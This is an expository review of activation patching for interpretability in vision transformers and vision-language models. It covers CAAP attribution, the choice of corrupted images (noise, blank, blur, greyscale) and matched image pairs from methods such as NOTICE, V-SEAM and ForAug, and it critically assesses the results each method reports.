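Causal Attribution via Activation Patching (CAAP), which Izadi and colleagues published in March 2026 and revised in May, works in the opposite direction. It starts with a blank image and inserts the activations that the network computed for one small region of a photograph. The main experiments use transformers with 24 blocks. For each image patch, the method

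1. runs the network on the photograph and on a white image, and stores the activations from both;
2. selects the image patch and its immediate neighbours, a 3 by 3 square of nine tokens (fewer at the edge of the image);
3. replaces those tokens in the white-image run with their values from the photograph, in every block up to the 16th;
4. lets the selected tokens and the CLS token continue through the remaining blocks, while the other positions keep their white-image values;
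5. reads the score of the chosen class from the CLS token.

The score becomes the value of the central image patch in the attribution map. If S is the set of selected positions, the state of the image-patch tokens in the patched blocks is

h(l, j) = photograph's activation if j is in S, and white image's activation otherwise

where l is the block and j the position. This is activation patching from clean to corrupted, with a white picture as the corrupted image.

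The inserted tokens have already exchanged information with the rest of the photograph. Izadi and colleagues regard this as an advantage over inserting pixels, but it means the map shows where the network stores evidence, which may differ from where the evidence was in the picture. For example, if a grass token has copied information about the dog, CAAP can give the grass a high value.

Stopping after two thirds of the blocks is meant to limit this. Izadi and colleagues found that tokens' preference for attending to tokens of the same object peaked in the middle blocks, while attention from objects to the background grew later. Insertion and deletion scores were also best when patching stopped at an intermediate depth. Inserting a single token without its neighbours gave the worst results of the four region shapes they tried.

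### One CLS token per image patch

An image with 196 image patches would normally need 196 patched runs. CAAP can compute all the scores together by giving the network 196 CLS tokens, one for each region. These tokens share a starting vector and position embedding, but an attention mask controls what each can attend to. The CLS token for region 50 attends to the photograph's activations at the nine positions around image patch 50 and to the white image's activations everywhere else. It cannot attend to the other CLS tokens.

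All the CLS tokens can share the image-patch activations in the patched blocks, because those activations are stored values that don't depend on any CLS token. The researchers run the white image once and reuse its activations for every photograph. Each photograph then needs one ordinary run and one run with the extra CLS tokens.

The later blocks are harder to share because, in the one-at-a-time procedure, the nine inserted tokens keep changing after block 16, surrounded by white-image tokens. According to the March description, the parallel version updates only the CLS tokens yet produces exactly the same map. The description does not explain how the two versions can match in the last eight blocks.

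Another shortcut precomputes how much the CLS token attends to the white-image tokens and replaces their separate contributions with an average. On CLIP, the combined insertion-deletion score was 40.73 without this shortcut and 41.12 with it, a difference well within the sampling error. The approximation works because the attention scores of the white-image tokens hardly change when the nine real tokens are inserted.

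### How CAAP compares with other methods

Izadi and colleagues evaluated the maps on 500 ImageNet photographs with the insertion and deletion scores described earlier. Their combined score is insertion minus deletion, here on a scale where 100 is a probability of 1. ViT-CX hides groups of image patches and measures the effect on the prediction. Libra IxG+ multiplies activations by corrected gradients. The baseline, "Pixels inserted", pastes the same 3 by 3 square of image patches into a blank image before running the network.

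| Model | ViT-CX | Libra IxG+ | Pixels inserted (recomputed) | CAAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 22.79 | 19.22 | 13.88 | 30.75 |
| CLIP-L/14 | 19.38 | 30.97 | 31.47 | 41.52 |
| DINOv2-L/14 | 28.51 | 14.18 | 29.62 | 36.98 |
| DeiT3-L/16 | 20.43 | 35.77 | 31.17 | 33.28 |

CAAP leads on three of the four models. On the fourth, DeiT3 large, Libra IxG+ has the better combined score because its insertion score is higher (69.49 against 64.84), although CAAP does slightly better on deletion. But CAAP beats Libra IxG+ on the base and huge versions of DeiT3, by 0.5 and 2.5 points respectively.

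The published table gives the baseline combined scores of 10.63, 14.93, 19.59 and 22.16, which do not equal its insertion scores minus its deletion scores, so the table above uses the recomputed differences. If the separate scores are right, pasting pixels into a blank image beats both ViT-CX and Libra IxG+ on CLIP and DINOv2, and transplanting activations adds only 2.1 points on DeiT3. Part of CAAP's lead over other methods would then come from testing a 3 by 3 region against a blank background, which doesn't require access to activations. If the error is in the separate scores instead, the benefit of using activations is larger.

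The March abstract claimed that CAAP "significantly outperforms existing methods" across models and standard metrics, but DeiT3 was already an exception. The May revision adds RISE to the nine rival methods, and both RISE and Libra IxG+ beat CAAP on ImageNet-Hard, a collection of difficult photographs. The March discussion listed only two limitations, that the method is largely designed for transformers and that it does not fully capture interactions between image patches. The May revision acknowledges another, that the inserted activations can take the network outside its normal range.

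Results on CNNs give less reason to transplant activations. On ResNet-50, CAAP's combined score was 49.24, compared with 47.45 for removing each region from the input. On ResNet-18, the gap was only 0.21. The revision describes the combined scores on CNNs as substantially smaller than those on transformers, but in its tables they are higher than those for the four large transformers above. Only the insertion scores are generally lower on CNNs.

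### What the scores can establish

The insertion and deletion scores also depend on reference values, here a blurred image for insertion and a constant for deletion. CAAP's procedure resembles the insertion test, since both add parts of a photograph to an image with little information. Picard and colleagues found that a method can benefit from using the same kind of intervention as the test, so this similarity may explain some of CAAP's advantage. The deletion score may also fall partly because of missingness bias.

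The researchers also appear to have chosen the region size and the last patched block using the photographs and scores from the main comparison, which could favour CAAP. Tests on other datasets reduce this concern. With a smaller transformer, CAAP scored 41.02 on photographs of pets, against 37.47 for ViT-CX and 32.27 for Libra IxG+. On photographs of food, its lead over Libra IxG+ was only 1.0 point.

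Comparing the maps with human outlines of the objects avoids reference pixels. CAAP's highest value was inside the object for 73.4% of images on ViT-L/16 and 82.8% on DeiT3, while the best other methods in the March comparison reached 53.1% and 70.3%. On DINOv2, CAAP reached 41.4%, behind ViT-CX at 45.3%. These percentages are multiples of 1/128, which suggests a sample of 128 images, so the DINOv2 gap would be five images. The outlines can show whether a map finds the object but not whether the network uses it, since a network that recognises boats from the surrounding water should have a map that highlights water.

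The blank image in CAAP is also a reference value. For a network with 196 image patches, at least 187 of the tokens that each CLS token reads come from the white picture, and these still receive some of its attention. Izadi and colleagues tried replacing white with black, the dataset's mean colour, noise and blurred noise. The location of the highest value changed modestly, but the insertion and deletion scores stayed close, which is good evidence that the colour of the blank matters little to the average scores. However, all five backgrounds lack the objects and textures of a real scene, so the experiment doesn't show whether a patch would have the same effect among the tokens of another photograph.

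## Patching with noisy, blank and degraded images

Activation patching requires a corrupted run, and the quickest way to get one is to degrade the original photograph. Researchers add random noise, blur the picture, remove its colour or replace it with a blank image. This doesn't require a second photograph, and a degraded copy keeps every object in its original position. But these methods remove different amounts of information, and some produce inputs unlike anything in the training data.

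### Where each corruption acts

| Corruption | Where it enters | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Noise added to the pixels | Before the tokens | Large shapes, average colours, layout |
| Noise added to the tokens | After the tokens | A weak copy of each token |
| One colour, or pure noise | Before the tokens | Nothing about the photograph |
| Blur | Before the tokens | Broad shapes and colours |
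| Greyscale | Before the tokens | Everything except colour |

Independent pixel noise mostly cancels out in averages. The mean brightness of a 16 by 16 patch averages 256 pixels, so its error is only a sixteenth of a single pixel's. The noise degrades fine textures much more.

Piórczyński, Masarczyk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs*, tested how degraded images affect vision-language models, in which a vision encoder turns the image into tokens that a language model reads along with a question. Qwen2.5-VL-3B correctly answered 65.6% of multiple-choice questions about real scenes with clean images, 50.8% under strong Gaussian noise and 53.9% under defocus blur. They also trained linear probes to sort images into five kinds of scene. Noise cut the probes' accuracy from 94.5% to 49.6%, but matching the mean and spread of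 each vector entry to its clean values recovered 82% of the loss, which shows that most of the scene information was still present in a shifted form.

Noise does more damage when it is added to the tokens. Suppose a token's entries have mean zero and standard deviation σ, and the researcher adds independent noise with standard deviation 3σ. The noisy token is about √10 (3.2) times as long as the original, and its correlation with the original is about 1/√10 (0.32). The network's normalisation layers shrink the noisy token back to about the original length, which leaves the original content at about a third of its usual strength.

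A blank image removes everything specific to the photograph. In a vision transformer, this makes all the image-patch tokens start out identical except for their position embeddings. The corrupted run is also the same for every photograph, so the researcher needs to compute it only once, as CAAP does with its white image.

Blur with standard deviation s multiplies the contrast of stripes that repeat every P pixels by exp(−2π²s²/P²). With s = 30, stripes that repeat every 60 pixels keep 0.7% of their contrast, while those that repeat every 224 pixels keep 70%. *When Safety Overrides Vision* (2026) used a blur of radius 30 and describes it as removing fine-grained evidence while preserving the global structure. Converting an image to greyscale replaces each pixel's three colour values with a single brightness, so a red and a green of equal brightness become the same grey.

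### From causal tracing to BLIP

Patching with noise comes from causal tracing, which Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022 to find where language models process facts. In the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", they added noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Eiffel Tower", then restored activations from the clean run to see which ones brought back the answer "Paris".

*Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability* (Palit, Pandey and colleagues, 2023) adapted this to BLIP, a model that answers questions about images. BLIP has an image encoder, a question encoder that reads the image through cross-attention, and a decoder that produces the answer. Palit and colleagues corrupted the 577 vectors that leave the image encoder, so their experiment could not locate anything inside the image encoder.

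They also multiplied the vectors by noise instead of adding it, drawing the factors from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 5. If every entry has its own factor, about 42% of the entries change sign. If all entries share one factor, which their description also allows, the vectors only stretch, shrink or reverse together, and much of the image's content could survive.

The test used 200 questions about colour, because BLIP answered 80% of such questions correctly but did poorly on locations and counting. Restoring a single state had a clear effect only in the last of the question encoder's 12 layers and in the last three layers of the decoder. Palit and colleagues suggested that the image may not matter to the computation until the end, or that the last layers may override what earlier layers contributed.

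The model's design makes the second explanation hard to dismiss. Every layer of the question encoder receives the image again, so after a researcher restores a state in the fifth layer, seven more layers add corrupted information to it. Restoring the last layer, however, directly repairs the output that the decoder receives. Restoring late layers could therefore have an effect even if the earlier layers did most of the processing.

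Palit and colleagues tried noise strengths from 0.1 to 30 and chose 5 as a compromise, since restoration is trivial when the noise is weak and impossible when it is strong. The average effect did not fall steadily as the noise grew, and they could not explain why.

### Three standard deviations, still in use

Noise has remained popular for vision-language models. In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (May 2026) used it to study why five such models report objects that are not in the picture. They added Gaussian noise to all visual tokens entering the language model, with a standard deviation three times that of the image's clean tokens. Accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell to about 50%, which is chance level. They then restored one attention or MLP layer at a time and measured the logit difference between the correct and incorrect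 answers.

Chance accuracy is a useful check that the corruption worked. It shows that the model can no longer use the visual information, though a weak copy of each token remains. BLIP's noise level was not justified this way.

Liu and colleagues sorted the important components into a group that supports correct answers and a group more active during hallucination. When they halved or quartered the outputs of the second group (in one model, only its ten strongest members), hallucinations fell by 40% to 76% and accuracy dropped by at most two percentage points. Scaling down random components did not help in the three models they checked, so patching with noise can find components that affect hallucination.

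Liu and colleagues also found that, on questions where a model had hallucinated, restoring the components that normally support correct answers tended to strengthen the wrong answer. They conclude that these components had come to represent the model's non-visual guess, but the same result could occur if the components carried a misread piece of the image. The clean run is itself wrong on those questions, so any component that restores its behaviour will push towards the error.

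### Noise and word swaps disagree in language models

Zhang and Nanda compared noise with word swaps, but only in language models. For factual recall in GPT-2 XL, noise gave a clear peak in the early-to-middle MLP layers, two to five times as high as the peak from swapping one landmark for another. For addition and subtraction in GPT-J, swapping the numbers gave peaks up to four times sharper than noise did.

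The two methods also picked out different attention heads. In sentences like the one about John and Mary, noise found one of two heads known to detect repeated names, when measured by logit difference, and swaps found neither. In sentences that must be completed with a later year, such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17", noise found three of the four helpful heads that swaps found, plus four others, when measured by KL divergence. Zhang and Nanda describe the two sets of heads as mostly disjoint, although these results show more overlap than that suggests.

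They suspect that noise breaks the mechanisms under study by taking the model outside the range of inputs it saw in training, though they call their evidence tentative. Some of that evidence comes from the heads that copy a name to the end of the sentence. On clean sentences, these heads gave 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. After noise was added to the second "John", they split their attention between the correct name (0.26) and the other one (0.21). After a swap, they worked as usual, but with the two names' roles reversed.

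Even an intact mechanism might produce this split between the two names, because the noise hides which one was repeated. That explanation fits the next experiment less well. Zhang and Nanda restored the earlier heads that steer the copying heads away from the repeated name. This recovered the whole logit difference after a swap (a normalised score of 1.04) but only about half of it after noise (0.49), which suggests that the noise had disturbed something else as well.

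Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping words wherever possible and accept noise when there is no comparable word or the tokens don't line up. Photographs often have both problems. Their advice therefore allows noise for images, but as a second choice after a related natural image, such as the goat that *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (2024) pairs with a puppy.

### Noise, black and white on Qwen3-VL-4B

Salazar, Frank and colleagues published a small test of the corruption itself in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (July 2026). They wanted to know whether the question's tokens, which can absorb information from the image, hold enough of it for the model to answer without the image. They ran Qwen3-VL-4B on a photograph and a question, stored the activations of the question's tokens at every layer, and copied all of them into a second run with the same question but an image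 of uniform random pixels instead of the photograph. They did not patch the image tokens or the final token, where the model produces its answer.

They then repeated the test with black and white pictures. The table gives the share of questions the patched model answered correctly, among those it had answered correctly with the real photograph.

| Task | Noise | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising an object | 81.9% | 91.7% | 91.7% |
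| Relation between two objects | 94.9% | 95.1% | 94.7% |
| Locating an object | 95.8% | 96.7% | 96.1% |
| All three tasks on drawn shapes | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Salazar and colleagues conclude that recovery is robust to the choice of corruption. That holds for relations and locations, where recovery changed by about a point or less. But for recognition, recovery was almost ten points lower with noise, and they do not explain why. The recognition set has only 144 questions, so the gap is 14 answers, which is still more than sampling error would usually produce.

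Their other experiments suggest a possible reason. When they patched the question tokens between runs on two real photographs, the answers to recognition questions followed the unpatched image 96.7% of the time. For relations and locations in photographs, the answers mostly followed the patched question tokens. The final token thus seems to read an object's identity directly from the image tokens. If so, random pixels could give it misleading evidence about the object, while a black or white picture might give it little evidence. Recognition also had 22 possible answers, compared with four to six for the other tasks, so a small disturbance could more easily change the result. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

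The unpatched model also behaved strangely on noise. When it was shown only random pixels and asked where a drawn shape was, its most likely answer was "now" in all 400 cases. A corrupted run like this is a poor guide to how the model handles an ordinary picture without the shape.

The larger problem with all three corruptions is that, as Salazar and colleagues warn, they may show what a model could do rather than what it normally does. Patching with a blank or noisy picture made the question tokens look sufficient for recognition, but patching between two photographs showed that the model hardly uses them for that task when it has a real image. Salazar and colleagues describe the question tokens as a fallback that the model uses when the image offers no competing information.

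### Choosing a degraded image

The kind of damage also affects where patching finds an effect inside a vision encoder. Piórczyński and colleagues restored one attention or MLP layer at a time in three encoders, using 15 kinds of damage and 100 images for each. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, restoring the first MLP helped most with blur and with digital damage such as reduced contrast, while restoring attention layers halfway through the encoder or at its end helped with nearly every kind of damage. No single layer in that model recovered more than about half of the loss. In InternVL3-2B, restoring individual early layers made the answers worse under blur-like damage. A researcher who tried only blur on Qwen2.5-VL-3B might conclude that the first MLP is the centre of its visual processing.

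These maps are still useful for finding where one might repair a model that receives bad photographs, which was Piórczyński and colleagues' goal. If a camera produces blurred images, blur is the right corruption to study. Blur becomes a problem when a researcher uses it to represent the absence of a dog.

A photograph of a corgi differs from a blank picture in its edges, fur, lighting and background, as well as in the breed of the dog. Restoring a component that carries any of these can improve the answer. Noise, blank pictures and heavy blur are therefore suited to finding components that carry any visual information the answer depends on. Even a narrower metric, such as the corgi logit minus the cat logit, does not exclude an early edge detector, because later layers depend on edges to tell the two animals apart.

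For this broad question, a blank image is easier to use than noise because there is no strength to tune and no need to average over random draws. Palit and colleagues, who used noise, averaged ten runs per image. The colour of the blank image can still matter, so it makes sense to try both black and white.

Greyscale is the exception, because it removes one specific property, colour. Patching activations from a colour photograph into the run on its grey copy tests which components carry colour information. None of the studies above used it, although it would have suited the questions put to BLIP. A grey photograph of a brown cow hides the answer to "What is the color of the animal?" but leaves the cow, the field and the layout in place. Greyscale could also help narrow down what the activations represent at Joseph and Nanda's yellow image patch on a goldfinch. An activation there should change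 much more when the colour is removed if it represents "yellow" than if it represents "wing".

Colour also helps the model identify objects, so removing it doesn't perfectly isolate colour information. The model may mistake a grey goldfinch for a different bird, and a component that restores "goldfinch" could carry the species rather than the colour. Researchers can reduce this problem by keeping only photographs of objects that the model still recognises in grey. With an ImageNet classifier, they would also need a metric that depends on colour, such as the lemon logit minus the orange logit, or a probe trained to predict colour from the activations.

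## Patching with matched image pairs

A photograph of a corgi on a sofa differs from a blank image in much more than the dog. If the second image instead shows a cat on the same sofa, patching effects come mainly from components that distinguish the two animals. Such pairs are hard to make without changing something else.

### Four conditions for a good pair

A pair is best suited to activation patching if

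1. both images look natural to the model, so that an unfamiliar input disturbs neither run;
2. only one property differs between them;
3. everything else stays in the same place;
4. the model gives a different answer for each image, and both answers are right.

The third condition matters most for image-patch tokens and less for the CLS token or the words of a question given to a vision-language model.

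Meeting one of these conditions can make another harder to meet. Separate photographs of a corgi and a cat easily meet the first and last, but the sofa, the light and the camera angle will usually differ too. Editing the corgi into a cat keeps the sofa in place, but a cat squeezed into a corgi's outline looks odd, and giving it a natural outline means redrawing some of the cushion. Removing the dog may leave its shadow and lead behind, and deleting those makes the picture more plausible but changes more than the dog. A smaller edit, such as replacing only the snout, may leave so much evidence of the corgi that the model still outputs "corgi".

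| Type of pair | What stays the same | What else can change |
|---|---|---|
| Two photographs with matching labels | The labelled contents, apart from one | Background, light, size and position |
| A photograph and its mirror image | All the contents | The position of everything |
| Two rendered scenes | Whatever the programmer keeps fixed | Very little, but both images are artificial |
| Object removed and the hole filled | The background | Shadows and reflections no longer make sense |
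| Local edit by a generative model | Most of the picture | Details near the edit, and sometimes far from it |
| Text added to a photograph | Everything the letters don't cover | Writing is present, whatever it means |

### NOTICE: pairs chosen by their labels

In *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues describe NOTICE, a method that searches labelled datasets for pairs of photographs whose labels differ in one element. They tested it on BLIP and on LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model that processes image tokens and words in one sequence.

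| Dataset | What differs | Example | BLIP accuracy | LLaVA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVO-Probes | Subject, verb or object | Puppy or goat lying on grass | 16.1% | 40.9% |
| MIT-States | State of an object | Modern or ancient building | 44.6% | 67.8% |
| Facial Expressions | Emotion | Happy or angry face | 66.1% | 79.3% |

Each question offered the correct answer and one alternative, such as "Is this person feeling happy or angry?" The accuracies are low for a choice between two options partly because answers with the wrong capitalisation or verb form counted as errors. The researchers kept 500 examples per task that BLIP had answered correctly, half with the correct option first. They do not describe a similar check on the second image, so BLIP may not have recognised the goat.

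They then patched attention and MLP layers at each word of the question. This avoids the alignment problem because the question is the same in both runs, but it cannot locate anything inside the image encoder.

With matched photographs, patching the MLPs had an effect in the early and middle layers of both models, whereas with Gaussian noise, it had an effect only in the last layer. With matched photographs, but not with noise, patching self-attention had its largest effect at the word for the correct answer. The maps of these effects from matched photographs also resembled those from swapping words in the question.

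Golovanevsky and colleagues conclude that noise is unreliable, partly because other studies have found middle layers important. The agreement with word swaps is encouraging, but nobody knows which layers of BLIP should matter for these questions. The experiment shows that the choice of corruption changes the result, but it gives weaker evidence about which result is right.

The position of the patch also made a large difference. In LLaVA, patching single attention heads at the correct answer's word changed the logit difference by at most 0.016 on average. At the marker that opens the assistant's reply, some heads changed it by as much as 0.4.

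In BLIP, three heads had effects more than two standard deviations above the average in all three tasks. Of these, only head 0 in layer 3 did so both when the image changed and when the text changed. Its attention maps show it attending to the object named in the question, so the researchers call it an object detector. Patching is evidence that this head affects the answer, but the description of it as an object detector comes from the attention maps.

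### Does a puppy-goat pair change only the animal?

The puppy and the goat are both lying on grass, but the labels do not fix the colour of the grass, the camera angle, the size of the animal or what is behind it. Golovanevsky and colleagues acknowledge that backgrounds vary but consider this harmless because vision transformers can recognise an object in many settings, citing Vilas and colleagues. But a model can give the same answer for an animal against two different backgrounds while its activations differ, and patching copies those differences along with the animal. Vilas and colleagues also found that background tokens often carry class information even after the object's patches are removed.

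The question limits the problem somewhat, because if the metric compares "puppy" with "goat", a component that carries only the shade of the grass should have little effect. Random differences that favour the puppy in one pair and the goat in another also tend to cancel over 500 examples. But regular differences remain, so if goats usually appear near fences and puppies near garden furniture, a component that responds to fences will consistently push the answer towards "goat". A single pair therefore changes the whole scene, and averaging over many pairs narrows the change only to the animal and its usual surroundings.

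A useful control would be to pair the puppy photo with another photo of a puppy lying on grass. Any patching effect between these two comes from something other than the labelled animal, so it gives a baseline for the puppy-goat pairs. The dataset already includes the labels needed to find such photos.

The researchers also made pairs with Stable Diffusion, an image generator, by masking part of a photograph and filling it to match a new description. In one example, a man sitting on sand becomes a man sitting on a chair. BLIP's layer maps for these pairs were very similar to those for pairs of separate photographs, so background differences are less likely to have produced the overall pattern. The test was too coarse to check individual heads. Some generated images had faults such as extra fingers, and simple words such as "grass" worked better than words such as "meadow".

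### Rendered scenes and mirror images

A researcher can control every pixel of a drawn or rendered image. One experiment in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* gives the counting network an image of a small square and a rectangle, then an image of only the square. The network answers 2 for the first and 1 for the second. Copying the square's activation in a middle layer from the two-object run into the one-object run changes the answer from 1 to 2.

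The square has identical pixels in both images, so the difference in its activation must have come from the rectangle, through attention. Two photographs rarely allow this inference, because the same object seldom has identical pixels in both. But a network trained to count drawn shapes may work differently from one that recognises photographs.

For questions about left and right, *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* creates the second image by flipping a photograph horizontally. It keeps a pair only if the model answers correctly for both versions, and reports similar accuracy on the original and flipped images. Flipping keeps the contents but changes the correct answer, which is a rare combination in photographs. But it also moves nearly every object to a different image patch, so researchers still cannot swap tokens position by position. The method does not help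 find how a classifier recognises a dog, because flipping the image does not change the correct label.

### V-SEAM: editing objects, attributes and relations separately

Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025), in *V-SEAM*, criticise NOTICE because its pairs can change the background or the main object by accident. They edit a single photograph instead, and treat three kinds of change separately: objects (a chair becomes a table), attributes (a wooden chair becomes metal) and relations (a person riding a horse feeds it instead). They sampled 12,647 yes-or-no questions from GQA, a dataset with labelled objects and relations, and tested LLaVA and InstructBLIP, another vision-language model. Their procedure has five steps:

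1. A language model, GPT-4o, rewrites the question with one element changed, for example from "Is the chair made of wood?" to "Is the chair made of metal?"
2. A segmentation model outlines the relevant region.
3. An image editor, PowerPaint, redraws the region to fit the rewritten question.
4. The researchers inspect the images and discard about 10%, because the edit failed or changed something outside the region.
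5. They keep a pair only if the model answers the original question correctly for the original photograph and gives a different answer for the edited one.

The last step ensures there is an effect to restore, but it does not show that the model recognises a metal chair. The model may answer "no" because the edit made the chair hard to recognise. Asking the model the rewritten question about the edited image would help rule this out, since the answer should then be "yes".

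The procedure is also unclear for questions whose answer is "no". In one published example, the question is "Is the shirt blue?", the shirt is black, and the rewritten question asks whether it is black. An editor following this prompt would leave the shirt black. The description of the method does not explain how the answer changes for such questions.

Wang and colleagues measured how much each corruption changed the image by comparing the image encoder's features before and after the corruption. The table gives the average cosine similarity for three of the seven question types.

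| Change to the image | Colour | Indoor objects | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest Gaussian noise | 0.877 | 0.863 | 0.792 |
| Strongest Gaussian noise | 0.345 | 0.599 | 0.488 |
| Masking | 0.601 | 0.682 | 0.421 |
| Redrawing the whole image | 0.689 | 0.621 | 0.559 |
| Local edit | 0.917 | 0.897 | 0.854 |

Local edits changed the features least. But an edit that did nothing would have a similarity score of 1, and weak noise scored almost as high as local edits, so similarity is informative only when the answer has also changed. The row for redrawing the whole image does not settle the criticism of NOTICE, because NOTICE's generated pairs also used a mask.

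Patching suggested that both models connect information about objects with the question at around layers 5 to 10, and information about attributes and relations later, at around layers 9 to 15. But the three kinds of edit differ in size. Turning a dog into a cat changes more of the picture than recolouring a shirt, and the action edits changed the encoder's features more than the colour edits did. A fairer comparison would use edits matched for size.

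Wang and colleagues also raised LLaVA's accuracy on the GQA questions from 84.7% to 89.5% by strengthening helpful attention heads and weakening harmful ones. They found these heads by ablating them on unedited photographs, replacing each head's output with the average output of the other heads in its layer, so the improvement does not validate the edited pairs.

### Colour edits in studies from 2026

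Colour is convenient to edit because the object and its outline can stay the same. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) paired colour-altered images with their standard versions, then replaced the altered image's hidden states for every token at one layer with those from the standard image. In the published examples, three vision-language models switched their answers from the altered colour to the usual one.

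Replacing all the residual-stream vectors at a layer with those from the standard image almost guarantees that the answer will switch, because the later layers then do the same computation as they would for that image, at least for the first word of the answer. The test confirms that the two images lead to different answers, but locating the colour information would require patching only some of the tokens.

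In vision-language models, patching can also use one image with two prompts. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) uses an image with an altered colour, and one prompt directs the model to the picture while the other directs it to prior knowledge. Both runs process the same pixels, so editing artefacts cannot cause a difference between them. Patching then finds the components that determine which source the model relies on, rather than those that detect the colour. An image classifier takes no prompt, so patching it still requires two images.

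### ForAug: removing the object and keeping the background

For an ordinary classifier, the corrupted image can be the same photograph without the object. Żukowska and colleagues used such images to search for the circuits of individual ImageNet classes. The images came from *ForAug* (Nauen, Moser and colleagues, 2025), which separated objects from their backgrounds to train classifiers on new combinations of the two.

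To remove an object, their procedure gives a segmentation model the name of the class and of a broader category, such as "sorrel" and "horse". The model proposes up to three outlines. An inpainting model fills in the hole for each outline, and six classifiers help to choose the best version by the score

score = log P(fg) + log(1 − P(bg)) + 2 log(1 − |size(fg)/size(bg) − 0.1|)

P(fg) is the average probability of the correct class for the cut-out object on grey, and P(bg) is the same average for the filled background. The sizes are pixel counts, and the last term discourages very large cut-outs. Nauen and colleagues then discard images in which at least 80% of the area is inpainted, which removes about 10% of the backgrounds.

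The middle term favours backgrounds that no longer look like the class, which is what patching needs. But the procedure only chooses the best of at most three versions, and it sets no maximum for P(bg). On average, 91.0% of an outline's area lay inside the box that people had drawn around the object, so the outlines seldom spread far beyond the object. However, an outline that missed a zebra's legs could still score 100%. Żukowska and colleagues kept only photographs that the network classified correctly, but they describe no check that it stopped recognising the class once the object was removed.

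### Why background components disappear

Żukowska and colleagues regard the unchanged background as an advantage. Connections that carry misleading background cues have the same activation in both runs, so the search concentrates on the object. However, keeping the background unchanged can also hide a large part of what the network relies on.

Removing the connection from component u to a later component changes the later component's input by the difference between u's outputs on the two images:

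r(u, corrupted) − r(u, clean)

If u responds only to pixels that are the same in both images, this difference is zero. Removing the connection then has no effect on the output, so the search discards it even if the prediction depends heavily on it.

Suppose a network's logit for "boat" is the sum of 3 from a boat detector and 4 from a water detector. The inpainted image has no boat but keeps the water. Across ImageNet, the boat detector's average output is 0 and the water detector's is 0.5. The table shows how far the logit falls when the researcher removes each detector's connection.

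| Connection removed | Replaced with the inpainted run | Replaced with the ImageNet average |
|---|---|---|
| Boat detector | 3 | 3 |
| Water detector | 0 | 3.5 |

With the inpainted image, the circuit consists of the boat detector alone. It reproduces the full logit of 7 because the water detector still contributes 4 from outside the circuit. The circuit therefore looks perfectly faithful even though more than half of the evidence came from the water. It explains what the network adds when a boat appears on this water, rather than why the network outputs "boat".

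In a real transformer, the separation is less clean. After the first attention layer, a token in the water may contain information about the boat, so a component that reads the token can differ between the runs. Patching may then include that component in the circuit because of the information about the boat, but still not detect its response to the water.

The remedy is a second pair that keeps the boat and changes the background. Nauen and colleagues paste objects onto backgrounds from the same class or from any class, and use the difference in accuracy to measure how much a classifier relies on the background. Researchers could use the same images for patching if the boat keeps the same size and position. But the network may still predict "boat" when the background is a street, so the fourth condition will often fail. The researcher then has to measure a drop in the boat logit rather than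 a change in the prediction.

### Writing on the photograph

Żukowska and colleagues studied how words written on photographs mislead CLIP. They used the photograph with the word as the clean image and the same photograph without it as the corrupted one, because the word is the evidence under study. They wrote the word around the border, in many small copies across the picture, or once in large letters.

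These pairs are easy to produce and differ only in the pixels the letters cover. Whether the answer changes depends heavily on the word. With text around the border, "orange" became the top class for 83.2% of images and "espresso" for 79.7%, but "projectile" never did. Eight of the 29 words succeeded for fewer than 5% of images. Żukowska and colleagues used only 13 effective words to search for circuits, and even some of those often failed. For example, "zebra" succeeded for 48.4% of images around the border and 22.7% in large letters. Checking each pair is therefore safer than checking each word.

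A photograph with writing on it also differs from the same photograph without writing in two ways, the presence of letters and the meaning of the word. A component that detects any text will therefore differ between the runs, whatever the word is. Writing "orange" on one copy and "church" on the other would remove much of this difference, because both words have six letters, both often change CLIP's answer, and they can occupy the same place. This closely resembles swapping one name for another in a sentence, though it can only show how the model processes written words, not how it recognises a pictured orange.

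### Checking a generated pair

The researcher should first check that the model's answer changes to the expected one. If an editor turns a corgi into a cat, a classifier should predict a cat. A prediction of "cushion" suggests that the edit destroyed the dog without producing a recognisable replacement. They should also report how many pairs fail this check, because the images in the remaining pairs may be unusually easy to edit.

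Changes outside the edited region need to be measured separately. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026), which removes objects to see how scene descriptions change, notes that its image generator may alter content beyond the mask. The editing method also matters. In a few sample images in *Leveraging Foundation Models for Causal Generative Modeling* (2026), two common techniques that reconstruct the whole image with a diffusion model introduced unnecessary variations, while the paper's own, more targeted method made smaller edits.

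In a vision transformer, a researcher can easily check whether an edit changed pixels outside the mask, because the tokens of untouched image patches should be identical in both runs before the first attention layer. If they differ, the researcher can paste the original pixels back outside the mask and look for a visible seam. A sham edit, such as replacing one corgi with another, is also useful. The model's answer should stay the same, and any patching effect shows how much the editing itself contributes.

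Editing each photograph with more than one generator makes the results less dependent on the peculiarities of any one of them. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* remade all its images with a second inpainting model of a different design, repeated its evaluation of 19 vision-language models, and still found its main result, a gap between people and models. That study did not use activation patching, and comparable tests of patching results are rare. One of the closest is the comparison of photographs with Stable Diffusion images in NOTICE.

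*Where To Look?* (2026) reports a related test with degraded images that compares diffusion noise with blur. The correlation between causal importance and spatial alignment stayed close to zero for most vision-language models with both kinds of corruption, so the general conclusion did not change. However, the small correlation for LLaVA-NeXT changed sign, from 0.042 with noise to −0.022 with blur.

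Patching in both directions is more informative with a matched pair than with noise, because each run supplies activations from a plausible image. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026) applies this to vision-language models that judge whether an input is safe, and varies the strength of the patch:

a(new) = (1 − ε) · a(target) + ε · a(source)

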